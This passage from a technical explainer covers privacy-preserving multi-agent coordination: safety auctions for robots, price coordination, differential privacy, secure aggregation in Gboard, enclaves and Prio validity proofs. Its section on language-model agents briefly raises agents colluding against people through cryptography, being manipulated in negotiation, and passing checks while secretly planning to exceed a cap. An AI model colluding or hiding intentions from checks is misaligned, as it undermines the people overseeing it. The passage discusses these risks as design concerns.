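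*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) presents a method in which agents bid for the right of way. The method combines all the safety requirements into a single number, then auctions off the work of keeping that number in bounds.

### Many safety functions, one deficit

A safety function $h_k(x)$ takes the joint state $x$ of the agents and returns a number that is zero or more when the state is safe. For two robots at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$ that must stay 12 centimetres apart, it is $\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 - 0.12^2$. Other functions could measure whether the robots stay within radio range. The group is safe when the worst of these numbers is still non-negative:

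$$H(x) = \min_k h_k(x) \ge 0.$$

The minimum has a kink wherever one pair of robots takes over from another as the closest, and the method needs derivatives. Corbin and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation,

$$\tilde H = -\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_k e^{-\lambda h_k},$$

which never exceeds $H$ and so errs on the side of caution.

A robot that reacts only when $H$ reaches zero reacts too late. The standard remedy, a control barrier function, limits how fast the safety margin may shrink as it gets smaller. The robots in the experiment drive at a constant speed and can only steer, so their commands affect the distance between them only through its second derivative. With the settings that Corbin and colleagues chose, the rule for one pair is

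$$\ddot h + 2.4\,\dot h + 1.44\,h \ge 0.$$

For example, two robots might drive towards each other at 0.1 metres per second on parallel lines 10 centimetres apart. If neither steers, they break this rule while still about 60 centimetres apart, which leaves them time to turn.

The group's rule is $Au \ge b$, where $u$ lists the steering commands and $A$ and $b$ depend on the current state. Each agent also has a nominal control $\hat u_i$, the command that best serves its own goal. If all agents followed their nominal controls, the group would fall short of the rule by the safety deficit $S = b - A\hat u$. When $S$ is positive, the agents must deviate enough that their contributions $\Delta_i = A_i(u_i - \hat u_i)$ add up to at least $S$.

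### Bidding for the right of way

The agents divide one unit of "avoidance credit". An agent with credit $c_i$ in a group of $n$ makes the correction

$$\Delta_i = \frac{(1-c_i)\,S}{n-1}.$$

With two agents, the one with 70% of the credit makes 30% of the correction. With four, no agent can make more than a third of the correction, even if one could make all of it with almost no effort.

Each agent has a private function $v_i(c_i)$ that gives the value it places on $c_i$ units of credit, with diminishing returns. It bids only two numbers, a price per unit and the most it wants to buy. The auctioneer serves the highest price first and charges each winner for the loss its participation causes the other agents, as measured by their bids. The agents take turns revising their bids until none wants to change. Corbin and colleagues rely on earlier auction theory for the results that an agent does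 best by bidding its true value for its last unit of credit and that the final allocation maximises the sum of the $v_i$.

The agents hold a new auction only when a deficit appears or when different agents become involved. Between auctions, they keep their credit while $S$ rises and falls. This saves computation, but agents must bid without knowing how much steering the conflict will require.

The agents' objectives are only partly private. No agent discloses its whole value function, but each bid reveals one point on its marginal value curve, and each revision may reveal another. The final allocation of credit also reveals how much the agents value priority relative to each other. In the experiment, the value of credit is proportional to $1 - e^{-5c}$. If two robots end up with 0.7079 and 0.2921, anyone who knows this formula can calculate that the first valued priority $e^{5(0.7079-0.2921)}$,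 or 8, times as highly as the second.

Corbin and colleagues tested the method on four small robots in the Robotarium, a remote-access robotics testbed. Robot 1 met the other three one after another. The comparison method picks the smallest overall change in steering at each moment and ignores preferences. In the auction, each encounter multiplied the value a robot placed on credit by eight, so robot 1 won 50% of the credit in its first encounter, 71% in its second and 92% in its third.

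| Robot | Turning with smallest overall change (radians) | Turning with auction (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| Total | 10.70 | 10.66 |

Both methods kept the robots at a safe distance, and the auction spread the turning more evenly without increasing the total. But all four robots got their values from the same formula, and none tried to cheat. A fixed rule requiring less swerving from the robot that had swerved most often would probably have done about as well. Corbin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and have not yet guaranteed that a robot can physically make the turn the auction assigns to it.

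### Coordinating by a price

An older method puts a price on the shared limit. Suppose agent $i$ would ideally use an amount $a_i$ of some resource, and using $x_i$ instead costs it $(x_i - a_i)^2/2$. The total may not exceed $C$. To minimise the combined cost, add a term that penalises going over the limit:

$$L = \sum_i \tfrac12 (x_i - a_i)^2 + p\Big(\sum_i x_i - C\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives $x_i = a_i - p$. If the limit binds and nobody is pushed down to zero, adding up these equations gives

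$$p = \frac{\sum_i a_i - C}{n}.$$

If three agents have ideal amounts of 50, 45 and 35 and the cap is 100, the price is 10 and the agents use 40, 35 and 25.

A coordinator can find this price without asking for anyone's ideal. It announces a price of 0, and the agents reply with the amounts they would choose, which total 130. It then raises the price by, say, a tenth of the excess over the limit, to 3. The agents answer 47, 42 and 32, a total of 121, so the next price is 5.1. The price keeps rising towards 10. The same procedure works for many other cost functions, since each agent only has to work out its own best reply.

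But the replies reveal the objectives. Anyone who sees $x_i$ and $p$ can add them to get $a_i$. Agent A uses 40 at a price of 10, so its ideal is 50. In the opening round, when the price was 0, A's reply was also 50. An observer who doesn't know the shape of A's cost function learns only the function's slope at one point from a single reply, but can trace the curve from replies at a series of prices.

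The coordinator needs only the total of the replies to update the price, so a secure sum can show it that total and hide the individual replies. This stops this leak as long as nobody can watch what the agents do. The price still reveals the sum of the agents' ideals to everyone, because $\sum_i a_i = C + np$. At a price of 10, the three ideals add up to 130, so any two agents that pool their ideals can work out the third, as with the compute totals.

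Keeping the price secret wouldn't help. If A learned only that it may use 40, it could subtract that from 50 and recover the price. A could do this even if the imaginary accountant whom everyone trusts gave it the number.

### Noise, encrypted constraints and hidden negotiation

Of the three main remedies, only adding noise can reduce what the answer itself reveals. Hale and Egerstedt (2015), in *Cloud-Enabled Differentially Private Multi-Agent Optimization with Constraints*, use a primal-dual method in which each agent keeps its objective private and sends its current position to a cloud computer that everyone trusts. The computer works out how close the group is to each limit, then sends each agent a signal for which way to move, with random noise added for differential privacy.

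One simulation had ten agents under six joint limits, with $\varepsilon = \ln 2$. The limits ranged from 10 to 50, and the noise added to them had a standard deviation of about 81, so a single message was nearly useless. The method still works because the agents take ever smaller steps and the errors average out. After 100,000 steps, the distance from the best solution had fallen from 13.2 to 0.27. Stronger privacy, which means a smaller $\varepsilon$, slows this progress. The noise term in the error bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

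The privacy guarantee covers a brief detour in an agent's trajectory but not the agent's goal. It makes two trajectories hard to tell apart only if they differ by at most 1, summed over all steps. An agent with a different goal would settle in a different place and stay there, which would add to the sum at every step.

Price methods can also produce totals that break the limit while converging toward it, as 130 and 121 did above. This is harmless while the agents only exchange proposals. But in Hale and Egerstedt's method, the agents carry out each step, so they may break the limit before they satisfy it.

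*Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (Chen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no trusted cloud while the agents are moving. Each agent randomises its own position before sharing it with its teammates. A team succeeds if it reaches a target without entering forbidden states. The noise cut performance by about 86% with ordinary plans, but by only 3% with plans designed to make the agents depend less on one another's messages. Noise therefore reduces performance little when agents barely need each other's data, but agents that must keep their distance from one another usually depend on that data more heavily.

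Cryptographic constraint solving gives an exact answer while hiding how the agents reach it. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) studies choices from a short list, such as which airline gets which airport slot. It distinguishes four kinds of private information: who takes part, which participants share a constraint, what the constraints are, and what the group decides. An airline may care most about hiding which airports it shares a constraint with, because that alone reveals a planned route.

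The P-DPOP family of algorithms arranges the agents in a tree. Starting at the bottom, each agent sends its parent a table. For every choice the parent might make, the table lists the smallest number of constraints that the branch below would have to break. The agent at the top picks the best option, and the decisions travel back down. The basic version disguises the tables with code names and large random numbers, while the strongest version, P²-DPOP, encrypts them. An observer also can't use the running time to infer how tight the constraints are, as they could with algorithms that search by trial and error.

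The tables grow exponentially with the number of other decisions they depend on. The basic version took under 30 seconds on a typical problem in which 22 agents each had to pick one of three colours, different from their neighbours'. P²-DPOP could schedule only four meetings among three people within a ten-minute time limit. It would run faster on today's computers, but its 512-bit keys are now far too short to be safe, and longer keys would slow it down.

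The third remedy runs the whole negotiation inside MPC. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara, 2025) considers agents that must agree on a set of projects whose combined weight may not exceed a capacity. Each agent has a private value for each project. The protocol starts from a random set within the capacity, adds or drops one project at a time, and keeps the change if the total value rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the total value, to avoid stopping at a set that no single change would improve. It reveals only the final agreement and its total value.

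With 17 agents and 100 rounds, this took 10,659 seconds, or about three hours, and generated 2.3 terabytes of messages. A version that showed everyone the intermediate proposals took 677 seconds and generated 71 gigabytes. Sakuma and colleagues ran all the parties on one laptop, so these times include no network delay. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link would add about five hours. The agents must also trust that no two of the three mediators, which hold the pieces of the secret values, will collude. Because the search is heuristic, it may miss a better agreement.

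### Why an agent would lie about its costs

None of these remedies stops an agent from misstating what it wants. In the price example, suppose A claims an ideal of 65 instead of 50. The price rises to 15, A gets the 50 it wanted, and B and C drop to 30 and 20. A's cost falls from 50 to 0, but the combined cost rises from 150 to 225. B and C have the same incentive, so the claims can escalate without end.

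Léauté and Faltings treat this as a separate problem, but point out that lying carries some risk in their setting. An agent that understates its constraints may get a decision that violates its real ones, and an agent that overstates them may leave the group with no solution.

If agents must pay the price for each unit they use, they can gain by understating their ideal use rather than overstating it. An honest A would pay 400 for its 40 units and bear a cost of 50, for a total of 450. If A claims an ideal of 35, the price falls from 10 to 5. A then gets 30 units, pays 150 and bears a cost of 200, for a total of 350.

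Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for self-interested participants, has a better payment rule, a version of which Corbin and colleagues use in their auction. Each agent pays for the harm its presence does to the others. Without A, B and C could have their full 45 and 35 under the cap. If A is honest, all three agents give up 10 units at a cost of 50 each, so A pays 100 and bears 150 in total. If A claims 65, its own cost falls to 0, but B and C now lose 112.5 each and A's bill rises to 225. Under this rule, an agent's bill plus its own cost equals the group's total cost minus an amount the agent can't influence, so the agent does best when the group's total cost is lowest, which it achieves by being honest.

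The rule has its own problems. In the example, all three agents pay 100, and the money has to leave the group because refunds that depended on the outcome would give agents a reason to lie again. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule can in general make honesty everyone's best choice, pick the cheapest allocation and balance the payments all at once. Agents can also still gain by colluding. The parties need a currency that they all value, and whoever has the most of it can pay to avoid making concessions. That may be acceptable between delivery firms, but rival governments seem unlikely to settle a safety limit by auction.

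Payment rules also cover only the reports they were designed for. The safety deficit in Corbin and colleagues' method depends on what each agent says it would otherwise have done. Suppose two robots with equal credit face a deficit of 10, so each should contribute 5. If robot 1 falsely claims that it planned a more dangerous turn, the deficit rises to 14 and each share to 7. But robot 1 meets 4 of its 7 by cancelling a turn it never meant to make, so it really contributes 3 while robot 2 contributes 7, even if both bid honestly.

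The joint limit still holds in all these cases, although lying about an objective wastes resources and shifts burdens. A's false claim of 65, for example, leads to an unfair split, but the total is still 100 units. The limit can break when a developer lies about its actions. If a developer accepts 40 units and secretly uses 60, the group exceeds its cap, and no payment rule can reveal that.

### Language-model agents and Scaling Trust

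The agents discussed so far have objectives that can be written as formulas. An agent built on a language model usually gets its goals from instructions in ordinary language, and it may reveal them in conversation. Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public effort to make dealings between such agents secure. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), the programme will build tools that let agents interact securely in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences.

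ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), divides the work into four components. One turns a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, and another negotiates a shared policy with other agents. A "security reasoner" then chooses or designs a protocol to carry out that policy, and a reporting tool gives the user evidence of what happened. ARIA expects to focus on negotiation and the security reasoner. It leaves open whether agents can safely negotiate in natural language, since the other side may manipulate them. It also lists the risk that agents that know cryptography could use it to collude against people.

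Teams can apply for £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA is also paying for an Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Red teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The thesis describes a plan to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their security policies. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027. So far, it has released an initial specification.

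Most existing work comes from 14 short exploratory projects that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026. In one, described in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro and colleagues had two language-model agents negotiate a contract and then enforce it as a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out the agreed terms automatically. Marro wants to extend this to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. A smart contract can reliably move money that the agents have deposited, but checking whether a drone kept its distance requires outside evidence. On most blockchains, anyone can also read the terms, which may reveal what each side wanted.

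### Safe actions and safe objectives

ARIA's thesis argues that work on coordination can progress even with "misaligned" agents. That is plausible for joint limits, because checking an action doesn't require knowing the objective behind it. The test $Au \ge b$ uses the robots' positions and commands, and gives the same result whether a robot is carrying medicine or spying on a factory. Compliance with a compute cap likewise depends on how much compute each developer used, not on its purpose.

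Certifying that an objective is safe is much harder, because it requires showing that every action the agent might choose in pursuit of it, in every situation, respects the limit. Whether an objective is safe also depends on the other agents. If A wants 50 units under a cap of 100, the total stays within the cap when B and C want 20 each but exceeds it when they want 45 and 35. A certificate for A's objective alone therefore can't show that the limit will hold, even if A reveals all of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. Language models add another obstacle, because a zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement to prove and nobody knows how to read a complete objective out of a model's weights.

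Checking actions catches only the harms written into the safety functions, and only while the checks are running. An agent that intends to exceed the cap next year passes every check until then, so the parties have to keep checking for as long as the agents operate.

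## Phones train a shared model through secure aggregation

A phone keyboard predicts words better if its language model has learned from what people type, but few people want to hand over their messages. Federated learning trains the model without collecting them. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and Google uses it for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to hundreds or thousands of phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own text and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's numerical parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

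An update can still reveal the text behind it. A language model stores a row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and some of these rows change only when the model trains on a message containing their word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, point out that someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes learn individual words its owner typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates. The paper's protocol, secure aggregation, reveals that sum without revealing any individual update.

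The method that the three developers used for their compute totals would require phones to send too much data. Each developer sent each of the others a piece as long as its own data. A phone with a million-entry update would have to send a million-entry piece to each of many other phones, over a mobile connection that might fail.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C each have a single number as their update, 4, 7 and 2 respectively. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask: 38 for A and B, 91 for A and C, and 15 for B and C. In each pair, the phone whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

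| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +38 +91 | 33 |
| B | 7 | −38 +15 | 84 |
| C | 2 | −91 −15 | 96 |
| Sum (mod 100) | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Each number the server receives looks random, but every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum.

A real update needs a mask for every entry. To avoid sending such long masks, each pair of phones agrees on a short seed, which both phones expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They get the seed from a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each phone sends its public key to the other through the server, then combines its own secret key with the public key it receives, and both arrive at the same seed. The server cannot calculate the seed from the public keys.

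### When a phone drops out

If C loses its connection before sending its 96, the server has only 33 and 84, which add up to 17 modulo 100. The true sum for A and B is 11. The extra 6 comes from the masks they shared with C, since 91 + 15 is 6 modulo 100.

To make this repairable, each phone splits its secret key at the start with Shamir's scheme and gives the other phones one share each. When C drops out, A and B send the server their shares of C's key. The server reconstructs the key, recalculates the two masks and corrects the sum to 11. Any large enough group of remaining phones can supply the shares needed for this repair. If A and B instead had to report the masks they shared with C, the repair would fail if B dropped out too.

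The repair creates a new risk, because C may only have been slow. If C's 96 arrives after the server has reconstructed C's key, the server can add back 91 and 15 to get 202, which reveals C's private value, 2. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out.

Each phone therefore adds a second mask, which it generates on its own and also splits into shares. With second masks of 20, 57 and 64, the phones send 53, 41 and 60. The remaining phones help the server remove the second mask of a phone that reported or reconstruct the key of a phone that dropped out, but never both for the same phone. If all three report, the server subtracts the second masks from the total and gets 13 as before. If it declares C missing and then receives C's 60, it can remove the 91 and 15, but this leaves 66, in which the mask of 64 still hides C's value.

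A dishonest server could also tell some phones that C had reported and others that it had dropped out, to collect both kinds of share. In a stronger version of the protocol, the phones sign the list of survivors they received and continue only if at least $t$ phones signed the same list. The server also needs $t$ shares to reconstruct anything. With 1,000 phones and $t = 501$, two contradictory lists cannot both get enough signatures if each phone signs only one. If 333 of the phones collude with the server and sign both lists, $t$ must be at least 667.

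Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype used the elliptic curve P-256 for the key exchange, so breaking that curve would expose the updates from any round the server had recorded.

### What it costs

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the semi-honest version between distant data centres, with 1,000 simulated phones and 100,000 entries per update. A round took 28 seconds, and each phone transferred 1.15 megabytes, about one and a half times the size of the update alone.

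The server's computing time increases sharply when phones drop out. In a separate test, it rose from 5 seconds with no dropouts to 181 seconds when 10% of the phones dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each missing phone, the server has to regenerate the masks that phone shared with every remaining phone. With 300 phones missing and 700 remaining, the server has to regenerate 210,000 masks of 100,000 entries each.

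*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces this load by having each phone share masks with a small set of neighbours instead of with everyone. The number of neighbours grows only with the logarithm of the number of phones. In the semi-honest version, the load on each phone with a billion participants is the same as in the 2017 protocol with a thousand.

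Phones still had to wait for one another. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that become available at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and by then some of the first may have gone offline. In Willow, a phone sends one message and can then leave. It encrypts its update under its own short key, and the server adds up the encrypted updates without reading them. A committee, which can consist of other phones, then helps the server obtain a key that decrypts only the total. For an update with 100,000 entries, a phone uploads less than 500 kilobytes.

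This convenience requires a new trust assumption, that the server does not collude with a majority of the committee. Willow also relies on Ring-LWE, one of the lattice problems now in doubt. *DisAgg*, a more recent protocol, also uses a small committee of phones, which does the adding itself.

### The keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard language models, each with roughly 2 to 6 million parameters. Google trained most of them with at least 6,500 phones per round. The estimated number of phones that could take part ranged from 0.83 million for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

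Only two of these models used secure aggregation, one for English in the US and one for Spanish in Spain. Xu and colleagues found that secure aggregation was notably slower and hard to combine with the large rounds that gave good privacy in other respects. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) mentions a third production model, with about 1,000 parameters, that helps decide when to correct a word during typing.

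For the other models, no cryptography stopped the server from reading individual updates. Google relied on access controls, code reviews and a rule that the server must aggregate updates immediately and never log them. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says that secure aggregation did not spread more widely because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages.

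### What the sum gives away

The sum can expose someone even when the individual updates are hidden. If only one phone in a round has typed a rare word, the changes to some of the model's numbers for that word come from that phone alone. The server may not know which phone it was, but a name or an unusual phrase can identify the writer. A model trained on such sums can also memorise the phrase and later suggest it to strangers.

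Google addresses this with differential privacy. Each phone scales down its update, if necessary, so that its length as a vector is at most a fixed number $C$. The server then adds random noise to the sum. In most of Xu and colleagues' models, the noise in each entry had a standard deviation of $7C$. Averaging over 6,500 phones reduces that to about $0.001C$, which is small enough that the model can still be trained.

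Privacy also depends on how often the same phone takes part, so a timer on each phone makes it wait two to six days before contributing again. The timer works better where more phones are available. Portugal's model had the weakest privacy guarantee of the next-word prediction models that Xu and colleagues list.

These guarantees protect everything a phone contributes, not just one message. They also allow a small extra term $\delta$, which Google sets to $10^{-10}$, on the right-hand side of the definition of differential privacy. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives values of $\varepsilon$ for more than 30 Gboard models. The last column of this table shows $e^\varepsilon$, the largest factor by which one phone's data can change the probability of any result, ignoring $\delta$.

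| Model | $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest guarantee among the models | 13.69 | About 880,000 |
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | About 7,300 |
| Spanish in Spain, improved version | 5.37 | About 215 |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 3.42 | About 31 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.994 | 2.7 |

For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Xu and Zhang describe an $\varepsilon$ of 10 as reasonable and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 as strong. Taken literally, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a factor of 22,000. But this is a worst-case bound, and Xu and Zhang cite audits suggesting that models trained this way may leak much less.

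### A server that cheats

The privacy guarantee behind the published values of $\varepsilon$ depends on the server adding the noise, so it protects phone owners from people who use or study the finished model but not from a server that leaves the noise out. In the deployments that Zhang and colleagues describe, secure aggregation also depended on the server following the protocol, at least when it passed on the public keys.

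A server that breaks the protocol can isolate phone A's update by grouping A with fake phones of its own, then subtracting their updates from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that it could also use fake phones to collect all the shares of A's keys. To prevent both attacks, they assume a trusted directory of public keys, which lets phones verify that they are communicating with other real phones. Such a directory is hard to run for millions of phones, but Willow needs one only for its committees.

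Even with real phones and a perfect protocol, the server chooses which model to send. In many neural networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A server could send B and C a version of the model in which certain units always receive negative inputs. Small changes to those units' weights would then have no effect on the model's output, so B and C would report zero changes for them, whatever their owners had typed. If A gets the normal model, the sum is just A's 4. The masks still cancel, and the phones detect no error.

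The phones could prevent this trick by mixing a hash of the model into the seeds for their masks. If two phones received different models, their masks would not cancel and the server would get only random numbers. But the server could still send everyone the same malicious model, for example one with a unit that responds only to a particular phrase. Changes to that unit would then come only from phones whose owners had typed the phrase.

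Noise that the phones add themselves offers some protection even then, and Google has combined this with secure aggregation. But each phone adds only a small part of the total noise. If 6,500 phones contribute equally and independently, the noise on one phone's update is about 80 times smaller than the noise on the sum, because the standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. A server that isolates one phone's update therefore also removes most of the noise meant to protect it.

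Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that, under this system, phone owners could inspect the software on their own phones with substantial effort, but had no way to verify what the server was running.

### Training moves into enclaves

Google now trains Gboard models in a different way, which Daly and colleagues describe. It builds on a design by Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*. The phones no longer calculate updates. They encrypt their training data and upload them, and a program inside server enclaves does all the training:

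1. Google publishes the training program in a public log that outsiders can read, along with the software that runs it.
2. A key service, which itself runs in enclaves, issues encryption keys. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the list of programs allowed to use its data.
3. The key service gives the decryption keys only to enclaves that run one of those programs.
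4. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the protected result.

This prevents the attack of sending phones different models, because the phones don't receive a model to train. Fake phones also help an attacker much less, because differential privacy holds even against someone who knows every other phone's data. That guarantee requires the noise to be added correctly, and outsiders can now check the code that adds it.

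The key service also keeps Google from getting the same result twice with different noise, which would let Google average the noise away. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time.

The new system also trains better models for the same privacy. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days. Most of the others never received any work, and 6.5 million started but could not finish. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Since the program has every upload before training starts, it can space out each phone's contributions as far as possible. In an English model trained for 5,000 rounds,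 no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight times under the old system. To give the same privacy guarantee, the old system would have needed almost twice as much noise.

Daly and colleagues measure privacy with a parameter $\rho$, for which smaller is also better. A standard formula converts it to

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best new English model had a $\rho$ of 0.215, and the existing production model had 0.641. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, these correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 and 8.3. People typed equally fast with both models, and training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, which is tiny compared with current AI models.

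Google had already used enclaves to find words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that this found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per phone per week, meaning that one phone's data for a week can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of 3. For a phone that contributes every week, the bound grows to a factor of about 59,000 after ten weeks.

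Audits now cover the server, but they depend on someone reading the log. A phone checks that a program is in the log but doesn't check whether it is harmless. If Google published a program that leaked data, phones would upload to it until an outsider noticed. Some settings and data-processing steps also stay private because Google can load them while the program runs, so auditors have to check that the public part guarantees privacy whatever Google loads. Daly and colleagues' sample program provides this guarantee by enforcing a maximum $\rho$ of 0.58.

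Under secure aggregation, only the phone itself ever holds a readable update. In the new system, the enclaves decrypt each person's training data, so someone who broke into an enclave could read them. To compute simpler statistics, Gascón and Raykova combine the two approaches by running a one-message secure aggregation protocol inside an enclave, so that individual data stay encrypted even if the hardware fails. Google is applying this method to SafetyCore, an Android service that supports warnings about unwanted content, to measure how often the warnings are right.

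### From millions of phones to three rivals

Using these protocols for a compute cap would take little computation or coordination. Each developer would mask one number instead of 100,000, and three developers can arrange to be online at the same time. But the phone protocols rely on having many participants, in ways that a small group of rivals can't copy.

A model learns about as much from 6,400 phones' updates as from 6,500, so the protocol is designed to finish without the phones that drop out. But if developer C drops out of the compute check, the sum for A and B cannot show whether all three are within the cap, and C may have dropped out to hide that. A check among rivals should therefore stop when anyone is missing, and the agreement has to specify what happens next, such as an inspection.

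Averaging many updates also limits the effect of a false one. A phone that keeps its update within the length $C$ can shift the average by at most $2C/6500$. Under secure aggregation, a tampered phone could ignore the length limit, but *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) lets the server check such limits without seeing the update. Most phone owners also have nothing to gain from lying about what they type. A developer under a compute cap does have something to gain from underreporting its compute, and a limit on the size of its input would not expose a plausible lie, such as reporting 20 units instead of 60.

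Public programs and restricted keys would suit rival AI developers better than they suit phone owners. Few phone owners will read Google's log, and Google writes the keyboard app as well as the server software. Three AI developers could each have their own experts read the short program that adds up their totals, and refuse to upload anything until all three had approved it. Van Overveldt and Ramage's key service also prevents the same program from analysing an upload twice, which would stop A from finding B's total by testing repeated guesses against it. The hardware is a bigger worry than it is for a keyboard, because a rival that hosts the enclaves has the skill and the motive to break into them.

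## Proving that each hidden contribution is within bounds

Secure aggregation hides invalid contributions as well as valid ones. Suppose a company wants to know how many phones have a certain app installed. Each phone should contribute a 1 or a 0, but a phone could contribute 5,000 and add thousands of nonexistent users to the count. The pieces of 5,000 look just as random as the pieces of 1, so the servers that add them up cannot detect the false value. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, point out that an app's developer has a motive to cheat like this, because popular apps get a place on the app store's home page.

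To get around this, each phone can flip its bit with some probability and then report it openly. The company can then see that every report is a 0 or a 1. But strong privacy requires a high probability of flipping. If 1% of a million phones have an app and each phone has a 49% chance of flipping its bit, the company would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that nobody has the app.

In Prio, each client (such as a phone or browser) splits its value between two or more servers and doesn't need to add noise to it. The client also sends each server a piece of a proof that the value is valid. The servers check the proof together without seeing the value.

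### Checking a bit that nobody can see

A number $x$ is 0 or 1 exactly when $x(x-1) = 0$. The servers hold only pieces of $x$, and to multiply shared values they usually have to prepare extra material together. In Prio, the client, which knows $x$, does the whole calculation in advance instead, and the servers only have to check it at one random point.

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a version for phones. Reduced to a single bit, two servers and arithmetic modulo 1009, it works like this:

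1. The phone draws two random masks, say 7 and 10. It constructs a line $f$ with $f(0) = 7$ and $f(1) = x$, and a line $g$ with $g(0) = 10$ and $g(1) = x-1$.
2. It multiplies them to get a curve $h(z) = f(z)\,g(z)$. At $z = 1$ this equals $x(x-1)$, so an honest phone's curve is 0 there.
3. It splits $x$, the two masks, $h(0)$ and $h(2)$ between the servers. It doesn't send $h(1)$, because the servers fill in 0 themselves.
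4. The servers use a random point $r$, other than 1, that the phone could not predict. Each works out its pieces of $f(r)$, $g(r)$ and $h(r)$. They exchange these pieces and accept the value only if $f(r)\,g(r) = h(r)$.

Suppose $x = 1$ and $r = 3$. Then

$$f(3) = 3x - 2\cdot 7 = -11,\qquad g(3) = 3(x-1) - 2\cdot 10 = -20,$$

$$h(3) = h(0) - 3h(1) + 3h(2) = 70 - 0 + 150 = 220.$$

Since $-11$ times $-20$ is 220, the servers accept. They can apply these formulas to their pieces because the formulas only add shared numbers and multiply them by public ones. The masks make $f(3)$ and $g(3)$ look random, so opening them reveals nothing about $x$.

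If the phone enters 50 instead, the two lines pass through 50 and 49 at $z = 1$. Their product is 2450, but the servers have filled in 0. The servers' curve therefore differs from the true product, and two different curves of this degree meet in at most two points. The phone passes the check only if $r$ is one of them, a chance of at most 2 in 1008. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest a modulus of about $2^{128}$, which makes the chance negligible. This holds however much computing power the phone has, so a broken hardness assumption wouldn't help it cheat.

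Larger numbers need one such check per binary digit. To declare 40 when the limit is 100, a client shares seven digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. The servers then confirm that the weighted digits add up to the declared number. The usual weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 would allow anything up to 127. Replacing the 64 with 37 makes the largest possible sum exactly 100. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, specify range proofs that work for any upper limit and need only half as many digits as their earlier ones.

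The same method can prove that one hidden number is the square of another, which lets the servers calculate a variance. It can also prove that a list contains a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which lets them count how many clients chose each option.

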